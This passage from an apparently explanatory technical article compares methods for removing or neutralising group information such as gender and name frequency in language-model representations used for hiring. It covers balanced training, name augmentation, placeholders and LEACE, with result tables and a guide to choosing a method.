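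Some group information remains. On the mention task, a nearest-neighbour attacker reached 57.3%, compared with 52.9% for a neural one. Simai and colleagues also tested directly for dependence by checking whether the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) was higher than it would be with shuffled labels. They detected no dependence in samples of 1,000 tweets. With 5,000 tweets, they detected it in 13 of 20 samples for mentions and 10 of 20 for sentiment, while chance alone would produce about one detection in 20.

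Reconstruction errors limit its use in a model that generates text. In a test on toxicity, replacing every final hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B with a decoded one raised perplexity from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding without changing the label did similar damage, so the damage came from reconstruction. Making the code four times as large reduced perplexity to 10.9.

### Leaving the information in place

An employer who cares only about decisions may not need to remove anything. *Balancing out Bias* changes how much each training example counts. An example with task label $y$ and group $g$ gets the weight

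$$\frac{n_y}{|G|\, n_{y,g}}$$

where $n_y$ is the number of examples with that label, $n_{y,g}$ the number that are also in the group, and $|G|$ the number of groups. With 60 qualified people in A and 30 in B, the weights are 0.75 and 1.5, so both groups of qualified people count equally. Engineers can get the same balance by dropping examples from the larger group. The table compares this second version with removal methods. The gap is in true positive rates, and time is relative to standard training.

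| Training | Tweets, accuracy | Tweets, gap | Tweets, time | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, gap | Biographies, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.6% | 31.0 | 1.0 | 82.3% | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| INLP | 68.5% | 33.8 | 14.0 | 70.5% | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| One discriminator | 74.3% | 22.2 | 36.1 | 81.1% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Several diverse discriminators | 74.5% | 18.5 | 109.4 | 81.1% | 12.6 | 2.4 |
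| Balanced training | 74.0% | 21.5 | 0.8 | 79.4% | 9.7 | 0.7 |

On tweets, balanced training matched a single discriminator in about a fortieth of the time. On biographies it narrowed the gap further but gave up more accuracy, so which is better depends on how much accuracy an employer will trade. (INLP and the diverse discriminators do better with more tuning, as the paper acknowledges.)

Balancing discards training examples, and on biographies it cut the training set from 257,000 to 37,000. A stricter version that also equalised the professions left 5,000, and accuracy fell to 66.1%. Balancing by frequency band as well would shrink the smallest cell further. Weighting keeps all the data, but on biographies it gave worse results than dropping examples, with 75.7% accuracy and a gap of 13.9 points.

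In data augmentation, engineers copy each training résumé several times, give each copy a name drawn at random from all groups and frequency bands, and keep the label. The name then has no relation to the label, so the task loss doesn't reward the model for using it, and rare names get more updates. This method needs a list of names but no group labels for the applicants. It doesn't guarantee removal of group information, and it leaves in other clues such as a college or a club. It also may not change the representations much, since the differences that An and Rudinger found in BERT survived fine-tuning on balanced names.

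Changing the tokeniser deals with only one way names differ. Splitting every name into single characters would turn both "Emily" and "Emilee" into sequences of common pieces, but the model would need more training to read names in this form, and the names would still differ in spelling and length. If a screener doesn't need names, it is simpler to replace each one with the same placeholder, which removes the name's frequency, spelling and token count together. In the recruitment test described earlier, removing names, pronouns and titles from the text did well but left other clues to gender.

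### Which method fits which situation

| Language model | Group labels | What has to be blocked | Tasks | First method to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Yes | Linear classifiers | One | LEACE, or SPLICE if the task head is frozen too |
| Frozen | Yes | Linear classifiers | Many | LEACE, applied only for the tasks that should ignore the group |
| Frozen | Yes | Any attacker | One or many | The autoencoder, or Obliviator |
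| Frozen | No | Frequency signals | One or many | A placeholder for names, or LEACE on log counts |
| Trainable | Yes | Unequal decisions only | One | Balanced training, then a label-conditioned discriminator if a gap remains |
| Trainable | Yes | Any attacker | One | Ordinary fine-tuning, then the autoencoder or Obliviator |
| Trainable | Yes | Any attacker | Many, including writing text | Adversarial training in adapters that engineers can switch off |
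| Trainable | No | Frequency signals | One or many | Augmentation with rare names, then a frequency discriminator |

The advantage of adversarial training is clearest when later layers use many hidden states at once, as T5's decoder does. The nonlinear erasers above mostly worked on one vector per text, whereas a discriminator can use all the encoder's states. The encoder can then change how it computes those states while the decoder adapts. The finished model also needs no extra component between its layers. But this argument is based on how the methods work, and the English detoxification results show that gradient reversal can fail badly in a model that generates text.

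For a single vector from a frozen model, there seems to be little reason to prefer a discriminator. LEACE takes very little compute and gives a guarantee against linear classifiers that no discriminator can match. Against stronger attackers, the best existing evidence favours the HSIC methods, since adversarial scrubbing was among the baselines that left attackers at least 12 points above chance on fine-tuned BERT. That evidence comes from research that introduced a competing method, and it covers gender and dialect, not rare names.

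Engineers can also combine methods. *Balancing out Bias* reports that adding balanced training to diverse discriminators or to INLP reduced bias further. LEACE takes little computation, so it is also worth fitting to the vectors of an adversarially trained model. If a linear attacker's accuracy on new people then drops, adversarial training had left group information that a single projection could remove.
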